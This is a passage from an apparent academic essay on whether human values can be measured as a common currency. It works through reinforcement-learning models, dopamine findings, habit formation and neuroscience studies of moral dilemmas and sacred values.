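Sripada's distinction between axiomatic and mechanistic theories is more useful for eliciting values, because a mechanism that uses values can still produce context effects. In his example, one job candidate has a better personality, another has a better work ethic, and people choose each about equally often. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles the first roughly halves the first candidate's share and leaves the second's almost unchanged.

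Decision field theory explains this through attention. Suppose a person's attention settles on personality half of the time and on work ethic the other half. With two candidates, one with a good personality and one who works hard, each is chosen 50 per cent of the time. When a third candidate with a good personality joins them, the two with good personalities get about 25 per cent each, while the hard worker keeps 50 per cent. The shares change even though the person cares about personality and work ethic as much as before.

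Decision field theory meets Sripada's definition of a common currency, although Vlaev and colleagues point out that such models never calculate a value for a whole option. Under such a model, an elicitor would not find a number for each option, but could try to use many of a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each attribute, provided that the model of attention was right.

That approach works best for attributes that people regularly trade off, such as rent against size. It also assumes that the weights stay constant. In the preference reversals, people seem to give money more weight when they name a price than when they choose, so data on prices alone wouldn't show how much money matters in their choices. Sripada's mechanism can accommodate this, since attention can depend on the question. But then two sets of weights describe the same person equally well, and the mechanism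 gives no reason to treat either as the person's real values.

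## Can a brain learn to choose well without storing values?

The repeater in the apartment example rents by the canal again because it went well last time, not because he has valued both apartments. Similarly, some reinforcement learning algorithms can learn to pick the best available action without recording what any action is worth. If brains learn like this, a person could choose consistently and well without storing a quantity for an elicitor to measure.

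### Four actions and some juice

Hayden and Niv imagine an animal with four possible actions, which pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A value learner keeps an estimate *Q* for each action. After trying an action, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward:

*Q*(action) ← *Q*(action) + α × [reward − *Q*(action)]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the estimate for the third action goes from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25, then to about 2.63, and so on towards 3. As long as the animal keeps trying all four actions, its estimates approach 1, 2, 3 and 3.

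A policy learner stores a tendency *h* for each action, which determines how likely the animal is to take it:

chance of an action = e^*h*(action) ÷ sum of e^*h* over all the actions

Policy gradient methods change these tendencies in whichever direction would increase the total reward. In a simple version, the learner compares each reward with a benchmark *V* and makes two kinds of change:

action taken: *h* ← *h* + β × (reward − *V*) × (1 − its chance)

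every other action: *h* ← *h* − β × (reward − *V*) × its chance

β sets the size of the steps. In the actor-critic model, the actor stores the tendencies and the critic supplies *V*, an estimate of how much reward the situation yields on average, given what the animal usually does there. The critic learns *V* by the same rule that the value learner uses for *Q*, but it keeps only one number for the whole situation.

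Suppose that all four actions are equally likely, *V* has reached the average of 2.25 drops, and β is 1. The animal tries the third action and gets 3 drops, which is 0.75 more than the benchmark. The chance of the third action rises from 25 to 41 per cent, and the chance of the fourth falls from 25 to about 20 per cent, although it pays exactly as much. The animal now tries the third action more often, which gives that action more opportunities to grow stronger. Hayden and Niv note that such a learner eventually settles on one of the two best actions:

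| | 1 drop | 2 drops | 3 drops | 3 drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner's final estimates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy learner's weights, partway | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Policy learner's final weights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both learners end up with 3 drops every time. But an elicitor who could read the policy learner's final weights would learn only what the animal does. The weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The critic's estimate of 3 drops doesn't help either, because it describes the situation and not any one action. If the third action stopped working, the value learner could switch to the fourth at once, while the policy learner would have to find out again which of the others was best.

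### Learning which option is better

Value learners and policy learners should respond differently when they also see what the rejected option would have paid. If both options pay out, a value learner should raise its estimate of both. A policy learner has no reason to change, because neither option did better than the other. Li and Daw (2011), in *Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update*, scanned people who chose between two options and then saw both outcomes. As Hayden and Niv describe the results, people's choices and the learning signals in their basal ganglia (deep brain structures that include the striatum) suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, as one would expect if they were learning a relative tendency to choose one option over the other.

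A relative quantity can still be a value, though. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* also found that activity in the striatum rose with the difference between the two outcomes. But in that study, activity also fell when people already expected the chosen option to do better. This suggests that the brain had stored an expectation of how much better one option was than the other, and compared the outcome with it.

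*Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment that Hayden and Niv consider hardest to explain by value learning. In each session, the 28 participants learned to choose between symbols shown in fixed pairs. In the reward pairs, one symbol won €0.50 on 75 per cent of trials and the other on 25 per cent. In the punishment pairs, one symbol lost €0.50 on 25 per cent of trials and the other on 75 per cent. For half of the pairs, participants saw the outcomes of both symbols after each choice. After the last session, they chose between that session's symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback or money at stake.

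The symbol that won a quarter of the time was worth 12.5 cents on average, and the symbol that lost a quarter of the time was worth minus 12.5 cents. Yet when people had seen both outcomes during training, they chose the losing symbol more often in the final test. Hayden and Niv explain this as policy learning. People had learned to choose the losing symbol because it was the better one in its pair, and to avoid the winning symbol because its partner won more.

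Palminteri and colleagues reject both that explanation and the idea that people stored absolute values. During training, people chose the best symbol in the reward pairs about as often as the best symbol in the punishment pairs. If they had stored only tendencies, they should have found those two symbols about equally attractive in the test, but they clearly favoured the one that won money. Palminteri and colleagues propose instead that people learn the average outcome of each pair and subtract it from what each symbol yields.

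Subtracting the true averages, plus and minus 25 cents, would make the two better symbols equally attractive, which is not what people chose. But people had apparently not learned the averages fully. The fitted model put them 33.6 cents apart when people saw both outcomes, not the true 50. If we split that gap evenly around zero, a rough calculation gives these values in cents:

| Symbol | Average outcome | After subtracting the true average | After subtracting the learned average |
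|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 | +12.5 | +20.7 |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 | −12.5 | −4.3 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 | −12.5 | −20.7 |

The last column ranks the symbols in people's order of preference, and its two middle figures are close to the model's estimates of −4.8 and +4.9. When people saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, the learned averages were just 22.4 cents apart. The same calculation then gives +1.3 and −1.3, so the reversal disappears, as it did in the experiment.

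Relative values make it easier to learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids a loss receives nothing, so a learner that uses absolute values gets little reinforcement for repeating the choice. A learner that uses relative values and expects to lose 25 cents treats receiving nothing as a gain of 25 cents. The participants learned equally well from rewards and punishments, which the absolute model could not reproduce. The relative model also fitted activity in the vmPFC and the striatum better.

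These results are therefore better evidence for relative values than for value-free policies. An elicitor could in principle recover the average outcomes by adding back what the person had learned to expect from each pair. Without that information, the elicitor would conclude that the person prefers occasionally losing money to occasionally winning it.

### Habits from repetition

Computational accounts often treat a habit as a stored action value. As *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* explains, someone with such a habit acts on the long-run value that an action had in the past, even if it no longer serves their current goals. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, developed an alternative in which repetition alone builds the habit. In its simplest form, the rule is:

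habit strength ← habit strength + α × (1 if the person took the action, 0 if not − habit strength)

This rule doesn't include reward. Someone who takes an action nine times in ten will end up with a habit strength of about 0.9 for it, whether the action is pleasant or merely convenient. In the juice example, an animal that always took the third action would develop habit strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, the same as the policy learner's final weights. The rule doesn't explain why the animal started taking that action.

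Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the idea in a study whose plan a journal reviewed before they collected the data. Repetition and reward normally go together, so they designed one task that varied them independently and another in which people followed instructions and received no rewards. The more often people chose an action during training, the stronger their habit was in the later test, and this kind of habit had little relation to measures based on value. However, the laboratory measures of habit did not agree with one another, and none predicted the habits people reported in daily life. The study shows that repetition can produce a bias towards an action, but it doesn't show how much of everyday behaviour works this way.

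Habits may also depend on value at the level of whole action sequences rather than single actions. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two sequences of actions, each for a different reward. When one reward lost its value, the rats kept making the individual movements but less often performed the sequence that led to that reward. A researcher who measured only the movements would have concluded that the rats were insensitive to value.

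In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) argues that researchers have mistaken the effects of other processes for reinforcement learning. She reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people who learned from rewards. A fast working-memory process and a slower, habit-like one best explained their choices, and neither was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also question the assumption that a few gradually updated quantities summarise past rewards and drive later choices.

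A model can store values without learning them gradually. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), people chose repeatedly among four keys that gave between 1 and 100 points. A computer search produced a model that stored a value for each key, but each new reward replaced the pressed key's old value. If a key gave 80, 75 and then 20 points, its stored value would be 20, although its average was over 58. An elicitor who measured the stored value would learn the key's latest reward, which is a poor guide to what the key usually gives.

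### What dopamine reports

The best-known evidence for value learning in the brain comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. When an animal receives unexpected juice, these neurons fire in a burst. Once the animal has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire at the light and not at the juice, and they fall briefly silent if the juice fails to arrive. A reward prediction error that takes account of future rewards behaves in the same way:

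error = reward + *V*(situation now) − *V*(situation a moment ago)

Suppose the light predicts 3 drops of juice and nothing predicts the light. When the light comes on, *V* jumps from 0 to 3, so the error is +3. When the juice arrives, the reward is 3 but *V* falls from 3 to 0, so the error is zero. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −3.

Such an error can guide learning about food, drink and safety together only if it measures them all on one scale. Armin Lak, William Stauffer and Wolfram Schultz tested this in 2014 with monkeys that chose between rewards differing in type, amount and risk. Dopamine neurons responded according to the value implied by the monkeys' choices, even when the monkeys compared food with liquid. This is direct evidence of a common scale in a learning signal, though only for food and drink in monkeys.

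The signal alone doesn't show what the brain is learning. Li and Daw point out that very similar prediction errors can train different kinds of stored quantity, and in the actor-critic model the error adjusts a policy. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* used scans of 39 people to try to distinguish the possibilities. It found errors about the value of the situation in the midbrain and throughout the striatum, as the actor-critic model predicts, but also signals consistent with updating action values. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024) found that models that learn action values reproduced the main features of dopamine activity, although the details differed between parts of the striatum. The brain may well learn a policy and action values at once.

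Some researchers doubt that dopamine carries a reward prediction error. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) followed animals from the beginning of training and found that direct policy learning explained their behaviour better than value learning. It proposed that dopamine sets how fast the animal learns rather than signalling whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. If so, a strong dopamine response would mean that the animal was learning quickly, not that it valued the outcome highly.

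Another challenge concerns the back of the striatum. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* discusses evidence that dopamine there signals an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and what it usually does. The repetition rule above uses this same difference. Dopamine neurons can also respond to changes that don't affect value. In 2017, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues reported that some dopamine neurons in rats fired when one flavour of milk unexpectedly replaced another that the rats liked equally well.

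It is also unclear whether the brain puts all rewards and punishments on one scale at the same stage. In Palminteri and colleagues' experiment, when people saw only the outcome of their own choice, the ventral striatum responded to gains and the anterior insula to losses. When they saw the outcomes of both options, the striatum also responded to avoided losses, and the insula stopped responding to losses. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (2026) found that when punishments occurred in the same setting, people learned more from rewards and the striatum responded to rewards more strongly. It also cites evidence that people learn about rewards and punishments separately and combine them only when they choose. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* reports that the prefrontal cortex similarly separates the value of a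 reward from the value of finding something out, and that the two interact in the striatum.

Dopamine responses are still good evidence that brains can put several kinds of reward on one scale, but the recent findings make it harder to assume that every dopamine response measures reward on that scale.

### A scale that works only during learning

Sripada counts the reward signal that adjusts a policy as a common currency. He adds that an optimal policy carries information about value, because it specifies the actions that yield the most value. He concludes that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency, some to choose and others only to learn.

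His argument works for the policy learner in the juice example, because if the animal could not tell 3 drops from 2, or compare juice with safety, it could not adjust its tendencies correctly. But the point about optimal policies is of little use to an elicitor, since the weights 0, 0, 1 and 0 show which action is best but nothing else about the four rewards.

The argument also doesn't cover every way of learning. Habits formed by repetition need no reward signal, and Sripada lists them among the alternatives to a common currency. Other learners could learn from a ranking of outcomes alone. Suppose one option always gives 3 drops, and another gives 4 drops on 60 per cent of trials and nothing on the rest. A learner that sees both outcomes and notes only which was larger will gradually come to favour the second option, because it gives more on most trials, even though it averages only 2.4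 drops. It needs to know that 4 is more than 3, but not by how much. Whether brains learn this way in a given task is an empirical question, and Sripada acknowledges that some researchers explain several of his examples without reinforcement learning.

Where the brain does use a common scale during learning, an elicitor would have to record it at the right time. *Neuronal activity in dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum* found that, in rodents that had to remember a choice until its outcome arrived, signals for action values were weak until the animals approached the reward. The signals then rose in the outer part of the striatum and faded about a second after the animals reached the place where reward was due. *Active maintenance of eligibility trace in rodent prefrontal cortex* describes earlier experiments in which signals for the value of the chosen action rose at a similar point in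 many brain areas. These stored action values count against the idea that the brain keeps only a policy, but a recording made earlier in the trial would mostly have missed them.

A prediction error measures surprise, so the elicitor would also need to remove the effect of what the person expected. One way is to deliver two outcomes, on separate occasions, to someone who has the same expectation each time:

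(reward 1 − *V*) − (reward 2 − *V*) = reward 1 − reward 2

If a meal produced a prediction error of +1 and a call from a friend produced one of +3, the call would be worth two units more. Announcing one outcome at a time might also work, because dopamine neurons respond to news of a reward, and the value of a situation with only one possible outcome is the value of that outcome. Announcing several options together would yield one number for the whole set. Each surprise changes what the person expects next, so the elicitor couldn't repeat the measurement many times under the same conditions.

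This method works better for juice than for most of what people care about. A woman may want her grandchildren to be happy after her death, but she will never experience the outcome. Her brain might respond to good news about them now, but that response would depend on how the news compared with her expectations, and it might not match how much she cares about their future.

### Choosing which system to follow

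Brains appear to contain several systems that guide action, and their outputs may have different forms. In an example that Sripada adapts from Hayden and Niv, a planning system estimates that option A is worth 12 units and option B is worth 4, while a policy learner only recommends B. These outputs can't be compared because the recommendation doesn't come with a value.

Sripada proposes that the brain compares the systems instead of the options. It estimates the value of relying on each system from how accurate it has been, how quickly it answers and how much effort it takes, then follows the one with the higher value. He makes the same kind of argument about how people select heuristics. He cites experiments in which people planned more when accurate choices earned more, but only if planning improved their accuracy. A rule to plan whenever the stakes are high would have increased planning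 even when it didn't improve accuracy.

The proposal has to avoid a regress, since whatever selects the system might itself need a controller. In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) argue that a theory cannot avoid this problem if habits run by default until a controller intervenes, but can if the brain weighs the expected benefits of control against its costs. The brain must still have some way to judge whether a system's past advice was good. For Sripada, accurate advice is advice that led to the most valuable action, so the scale for comparing systems depends on another scale for outcomes.

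It is also uncertain whether one system controls each choice alone. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that people's choices combined planning with simpler learning from past rewards, and that the signal in the ventral striatum combined the two in matching proportions. Such a blend may not require a shared scale for options. If planning gives a 90 per cent chance of choosing option A over option B, habit gives a 20 per cent chance, and planning has a weight of 0.6, the person will choose A with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62 per cent. Expected value could still set the weight of 0.6, as Sripada's account suggests, but this calculation doesn't compare A and B in units of value.

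An elicitor can learn little about a person's goals from the value their brain assigns to a system, just as with the value it assigns to a heuristic. Suppose that a woman wants to live near her mother and a man wants to live as far from his as he can. Both plan equally well, have equally unreliable habits and find planning equally tiring. Her brain would assign the same value to planning as his does, and the same value to habit as his does, although they want opposite things.

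## Are moral judgements computed from the same quantities as other choices?

A common currency would have to cover other people's welfare as well as food and money. If the brain weighs a stranger's pain on the same scale as a drink of juice, someone eliciting values could put a price on that pain much as they would on a snack. But many people say that some things have no price, and philosophers disagree about whether morality is a matter of amounts. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, while deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing, break a duty and can be wrong even when they lead to the best result. Psychologists also call people's judgements "utilitarian" or "deontological", regardless of those people's philosophical views.

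### The lever and the bridge

Much of the evidence comes from two imaginary cases. In the switch dilemma, a runaway train is about to kill five workmen, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge next to a very large man, and you can save the five only by pushing him onto the track, where his body will stop the train. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases. Yet in a large online survey that Marc Hauser and colleagues published in 2007, 85 per cent of people approved of diverting the train and only 12 per cent approved of pushing the man.

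Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed an explanation that grew into the dual-process theory of moral judgement. In this account, a fast emotional reaction makes people recoil from pushing someone to his death, while slower reasoning leads them to favour saving more people. Pulling a lever provokes little emotion, so reasoning usually prevails. Greene and Young (2020) describe research that distinguishes between representations of value, often within this framework.

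The theory began with a 2001 imaging study of two experiments with nine participants each. "Personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge, produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, areas the researchers linked to emotion. "Impersonal" dilemmas, like the switch, produced more activity in areas linked to working memory. Participants were also slow to approve of personal harm, as if they first had to overcome a reaction against it. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) found that difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople, also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports abstract reasoning and control.

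Brain injuries provided a more direct test. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six patients with damage to the vmPFC were unusually willing to endorse sacrifices like pushing the man. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* notes that such patients also lack the change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, that healthy people show before endorsing harm. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. These patients approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people and became more aroused during the task.

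These results suggest that emotion holds people back from harmful acts. They fit less well with the idea that only personal harm provokes this emotion, because Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC patients endorse more sacrifices whether the harm is direct or indirect.

### One process with a bias

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) argues that most support for dual-process theory depends on how researchers label the answers. In trolley problems, researchers typically count pulling the lever as utilitarian reasoning and leaving it alone as deontological reasoning. This works only if people reason in no other way, each kind of reasoning always leads to the answer assigned to it, and nobody makes mistakes. If half of the participants pull the lever, the whole group might have been counting lives and making frequent errors, or they might all have been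 guessing.

The evidence about speed has also weakened. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 response times and traced the slow approvals to a few dilemmas in which almost nobody endorsed the harmful act. Without those dilemmas, the pattern that supported the theory disappeared. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. People chose to save the larger group both times in about 74 per cent of cases, and switched to that choice on reflection in only about 11 per cent. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues studied more than 1,400 people and found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often they endorsed sacrifices.

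Areas such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex are active in many kinds of thinking, so researchers can't tell from brain scans of these areas that someone is adding up consequences. The dilemmas may also be a poor guide. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel showed a version of the standard set to five professional philosophers, who judged that fewer than half of the dilemmas involved a choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one.

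Quinlan and Cohen prefer psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop. Under this theory, people have a somewhat variable perception of what each group of lives is worth. They gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead, so they answer quickly when the values are far apart and make more errors when the values are close. The dislike of pushing is treated as a bias towards doing nothing, so someone on the footbridge needs more evidence before acting. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model explains over 90 per cent of the variation in choices and response times across several studies.

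The model shows that different answers to the two dilemmas don't require two kinds of reasoning. But people's dislike of pushing still needs explaining. The bias appears when a person uses his hands but not when he uses a lever, so it depends on the type of act, which the number of lives saved doesn't capture. Someone eliciting values who measured only the perceived value of lives would predict that most people would push the man.

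### Lives multiplied by probability

If moral judgement uses the same valuation system as other choices, activity in that system should follow the moral stakes. Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, scanned people as they judged whether it was acceptable to let one person die in order to save a group. The size of the group varied, and so did the chance that its members would die if nobody acted. The expected number of lives saved by acting is:

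group size × chance that the group dies without help − 1

Ten people who each have a 50 per cent chance of dying amount to five expected deaths, the same as 25 people who each have a 20 per cent chance. Activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum followed this expected value, while activity in the right anterior insula followed the probability alone. Greene told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that people make moral decisions with the same brain structures that other studies had found to integrate probability and magnitude in economic decisions.

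But the formula gives each case the same value no matter who is judging it, and people disagree about such cases. A person who thinks it is always wrong to abandon someone can still notice that 25 people are more than 10. So brain activity that follows the formula could reflect an understanding of the stakes that has little influence on the person's verdict.

Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*, came closer to the verdict by asking people for the ingredients. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the 28 participants rated actions on one scale from appealing to appalling and on another from beneficial to costly. They then judged the overall morality of combinations, such as a terrible deed that served a good cause. The simplest model of that judgement resembles the adder's method in the apartment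 example:

moral value = (weight on emotion × emotional rating) + (weight on benefit × benefit rating)

Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula correlated with the emotional ratings. Activity in the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear important for thinking about other people's minds, correlated with the benefit ratings. Activity in an anterior part of the vmPFC correlated with the overall judgement, and its interactions with the other areas fitted a model in which it combines the emotional and benefit appraisals.

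In patients, vmPFC damage shifts moral judgements towards saving the larger number of people. If the area merely combined the two ratings, as in this model, damage should instead make moral judgements less consistent, as it does to some extent with choices between foods. The shift suggests that the vmPFC supplies the emotional appraisal or gives it weight, and that people can still compare numbers of lives when the area is damaged.

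Damage to the vmPFC does not simply make people less moral, and studies disagree about how it affects their responses to unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Early studies found that patients with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did, but a later study found that they accepted them more often. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC has a well-established role in judging moral dilemmas, but that its role in fairness and cooperation remains uncertain.

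### The price of a stranger's pain

Answers to hypothetical trolley problems may tell us little about what people do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues gave people a version that seemed real, in which a machine would shock five mice unless the participant pressed a button to shock one mouse instead. No shocks were delivered, but participants didn't know that. Only 16 per cent didn't press the button, compared with 34 per cent of those who read a description of the same choice.

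Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, also used real consequences. They paired strangers and had one of them choose between options that each combined an amount of money with a number of painful electric shocks. The decider always received the money, but the shocks went to the decider on some trials and to the other person on others. In some choices the decider could pay to reduce the number of shocks, and in others the decider could accept more shocks for a profit.

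A model with separate weights for the two people's pain fitted these choices best, as *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (2018) explains. In a simplified form, the value of accepting extra shocks is:

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

κ measures how much the decider minds the shocks, and it has one value for the decider's own pain and another for the stranger's. The decider is indifferent when the money per shock equals κ ÷ (1 − κ). With money in pounds and invented weights of 0.20 for oneself and 0.25 for a stranger, the decider would accept a shock for 25p but would want about 33p to inflict one on the stranger.

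Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves. In a later online experiment with imaginary shocks, reported in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants chose fewer shocks and less money on 46 per cent of trials when a stranger would suffer and on 37 per cent when they would suffer themselves. They chose the extra money on the other 54 per cent of trials involving a stranger, so most of them were not following a rule against hurting people for profit.

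*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* repeated the finding about profit, but also found that people were unwilling to suffer shocks themselves for someone else's benefit, so the finding about profit doesn't show that people value a stranger's welfare more than their own. People may give a stranger's pain a high weight and a stranger's gains a low one, or they may care about not causing harm. Either way, an elicitor couldn't use the price of a shock from one kind of choice as a general measure of altruism.

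### Lives and money in different parts of the brain

Crockett's task required people to compare pain with money, so we would expect them to use some common scale. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, looked for a common scale when people didn't have to make that comparison. They scanned 25 students in Zurich during two tasks with the same structure. In one, students chose between 20 Swiss francs immediately and a larger sum later. In the other, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support so that the patient's organs could save up to ten people. The patient's past varied from no criminal record to serial killing.

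The researchers fitted the same kind of curve to both tasks. For the moral one, it was:

value of the sacrifice = lives saved ÷ (1 + *K* × *D*)

*D* comes from the student's own ratings of the criminal records and reduces the value of the sacrifice. *K* measures how strongly that rating affects the student's choices, and ranged from 0.093 to 7.08 across students. If ten people could be saved and *D* was 50, the sacrifice would be worth about 1.8 lives to the student with the lowest *K* and about 0.03 to the student with the highest. If the patient counts as one life, we would expect the first student to end the life support and the second not to.

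The curve fitted the moral choices nearly as well as the financial ones. The students did not follow a fixed rule, such as always refusing or always accepting once enough people would live. Their behaviour therefore suggested that they treated the value of a life as a quantity. However, moral and financial value corresponded to activity in different brain areas. Financial value corresponded to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. As the moral value of the sacrifice fell, activity rose in the right temporoparietal junction, the posterior cingulate and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A search for areas that tracked both kinds of value found nothing significant.

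Ugazio and colleagues conclude that the brain values lives and money in at least partly different neural currencies. But the tasks also differed in that only the moral one involved other people and medicine. With 25 participants, a weak overlap would be easy to miss. The areas whose activity rose with the value of saving the larger group responded about as strongly to financial value, so part of the computation may be shared. The researchers also allow that the brain could value lives and money in separate places, then convert both to one scale when a choice requires it, and they suggest that the vmPFC may do the converting.

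Brain activity also differs between kinds of moral judgement. Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues (2011) found that judging harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust engaged largely separate networks, with only the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex active for all three. In 2023, Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned 64 people judging violations of different moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, and found a distinguishable pattern of activity for each. These findings count against a single moral faculty, but not against a common scale for wrongness. Dang and colleagues found a general value signal for sounds and coloured patterns, even though these also evoke different activity. To rule out a common scale, researchers would have to show that brain activity for a lie and an assault judged equally wrong has nothing in common beyond what any two moral judgements share.

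### Values that people won't sell

Sacred values are values that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) tested whether people treat these values as very large quantities or as rules. They recruited 43 adults and scanned 32 of them as they read statements that ranged from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Participants then chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs.

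After the scan, the researchers held an unexpected auction. Participants could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that contradicted one of their choices, or they could refuse to sell. A roll of two ten-sided dice set the offer, and participants sold if it exceeded their price. On average, they put 59 per cent of their answers up for sale, with individuals ranging from 8 to 100 per cent. Berns and colleagues counted the answers a person wouldn't sell as their sacred values.

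Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which tracks value, was about the same for sacred statements as for others. If sacred values were very large quantities, they should have produced the strongest activity there. Sacred statements did produce more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people retrieve rules from memory. The ventrolateral effect remained when the researchers excluded statements about illegal acts, so participants weren't just remembering the law. Six to fourteen months later, participants gave the same answers on 96 per cent of their sacred values. They said they had decided these by right and wrong 73 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers they had been willing to sell.

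The auction is a weaker test of sacredness than it appears. The researchers paid each participant the average over all the items, so selling one more answer for $100 would have added only $100 ÷ 62, or about $1.60. Some participants may have refused because that was too little to make signing an unpleasant statement worthwhile. Berns and colleagues reply that the instructions told people to value each item between $1 and $100, and that few prices came close to the upper limit. People also sold more of their values in the auction than they had said they would in response to a hypothetical offer.

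The brain areas are no easier to interpret here than in the trolley studies. Berns and colleagues treated activity in the left temporoparietal junction as a sign that people were thinking about right and wrong, but Hutcherson and colleagues found that activity in the temporoparietal junction correlated with ratings of benefit. Berns and colleagues also found an area on the right side of the brain that was more active when people weighed costs and benefits. Its peak is only about 12 millimetres from where Ugazio and colleagues found a signal specific to moral value, according to the coordinates in the two papers.

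Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, studied people with much more at stake. They recruited 30 supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, from a sample of 146 Pakistani men in Barcelona. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for sacred values, which they would not trade, and for values they would trade. Sacred values produced less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, areas that previous studies had linked to weighing costs. The men were apparently not calculating, but they were not necessarily following a rule either, because a choice between very unequal quantities is also easy, and their ratings for sacred values averaged 6.6 out of 7. The review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) accepts the finding by Berns and colleagues but declines to extend it to religious or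 ideological commitments in general.

Economists can model a refusal to trade honour for money as a lexicographic preference. Someone with this preference always chooses the option with more honour, and considers money only when honour is equal. If honour comes in continuous degrees, no single number can represent the preference. Each degree would need its own stretch of the number line to fit different amounts of money, and there are more degrees than separate stretches that could fit. But if honour is either kept or lost, a single number is enough. For example, someone who assigns 1,000 points to keeping it and one point to each dollar will refuse any offer below $1,000. Below that amount, they make the same choices as someone who follows a rule never to trade honour for money.

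In a field experiment, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked Israelis and Palestinians about peace deals that compromised on sacred issues. Among people who held those issues sacred, adding money to a deal increased opposition, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced it. If people simply added up benefits, money should never make them like a deal less. An additive account could still explain the result if people treat the offer of money as an insult that counts against the deal, but then the value of money depends on what it is offered for, which is very different from how a currency works.

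People also judge one another for calculating. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital director who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. Participants thought less of a director who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two children's lives, they thought better of the director who deliberated. Someone who knows that others disapprove of a trade may deny making it, so a refusal in a survey is weak evidence that the person has no exchange rate.

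### Where a prohibition could come from

Fiery Cushman (2013) and Molly Crockett (2013) separately proposed that the dislike of harmful acts comes from the same learning systems that guide other choices. In their accounts, one system plans by working out an action's consequences, and another stores a learned value for the action itself. A child who hits people sees them cry and gets punished, and so comes to dislike hitting even when it would do some good. Crockett also gave a role to an innate tendency to withdraw from anything that predicts an unpleasant outcome.

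In this account, a moral prohibition is a negative number attached to an act. With invented values in units of one life, it might work like this:

| | Lives saved minus lives lost | Learned value of the act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever, save 5 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Push the man, save 5 | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Push the man, save 500 | +499 | −6 | +493 |

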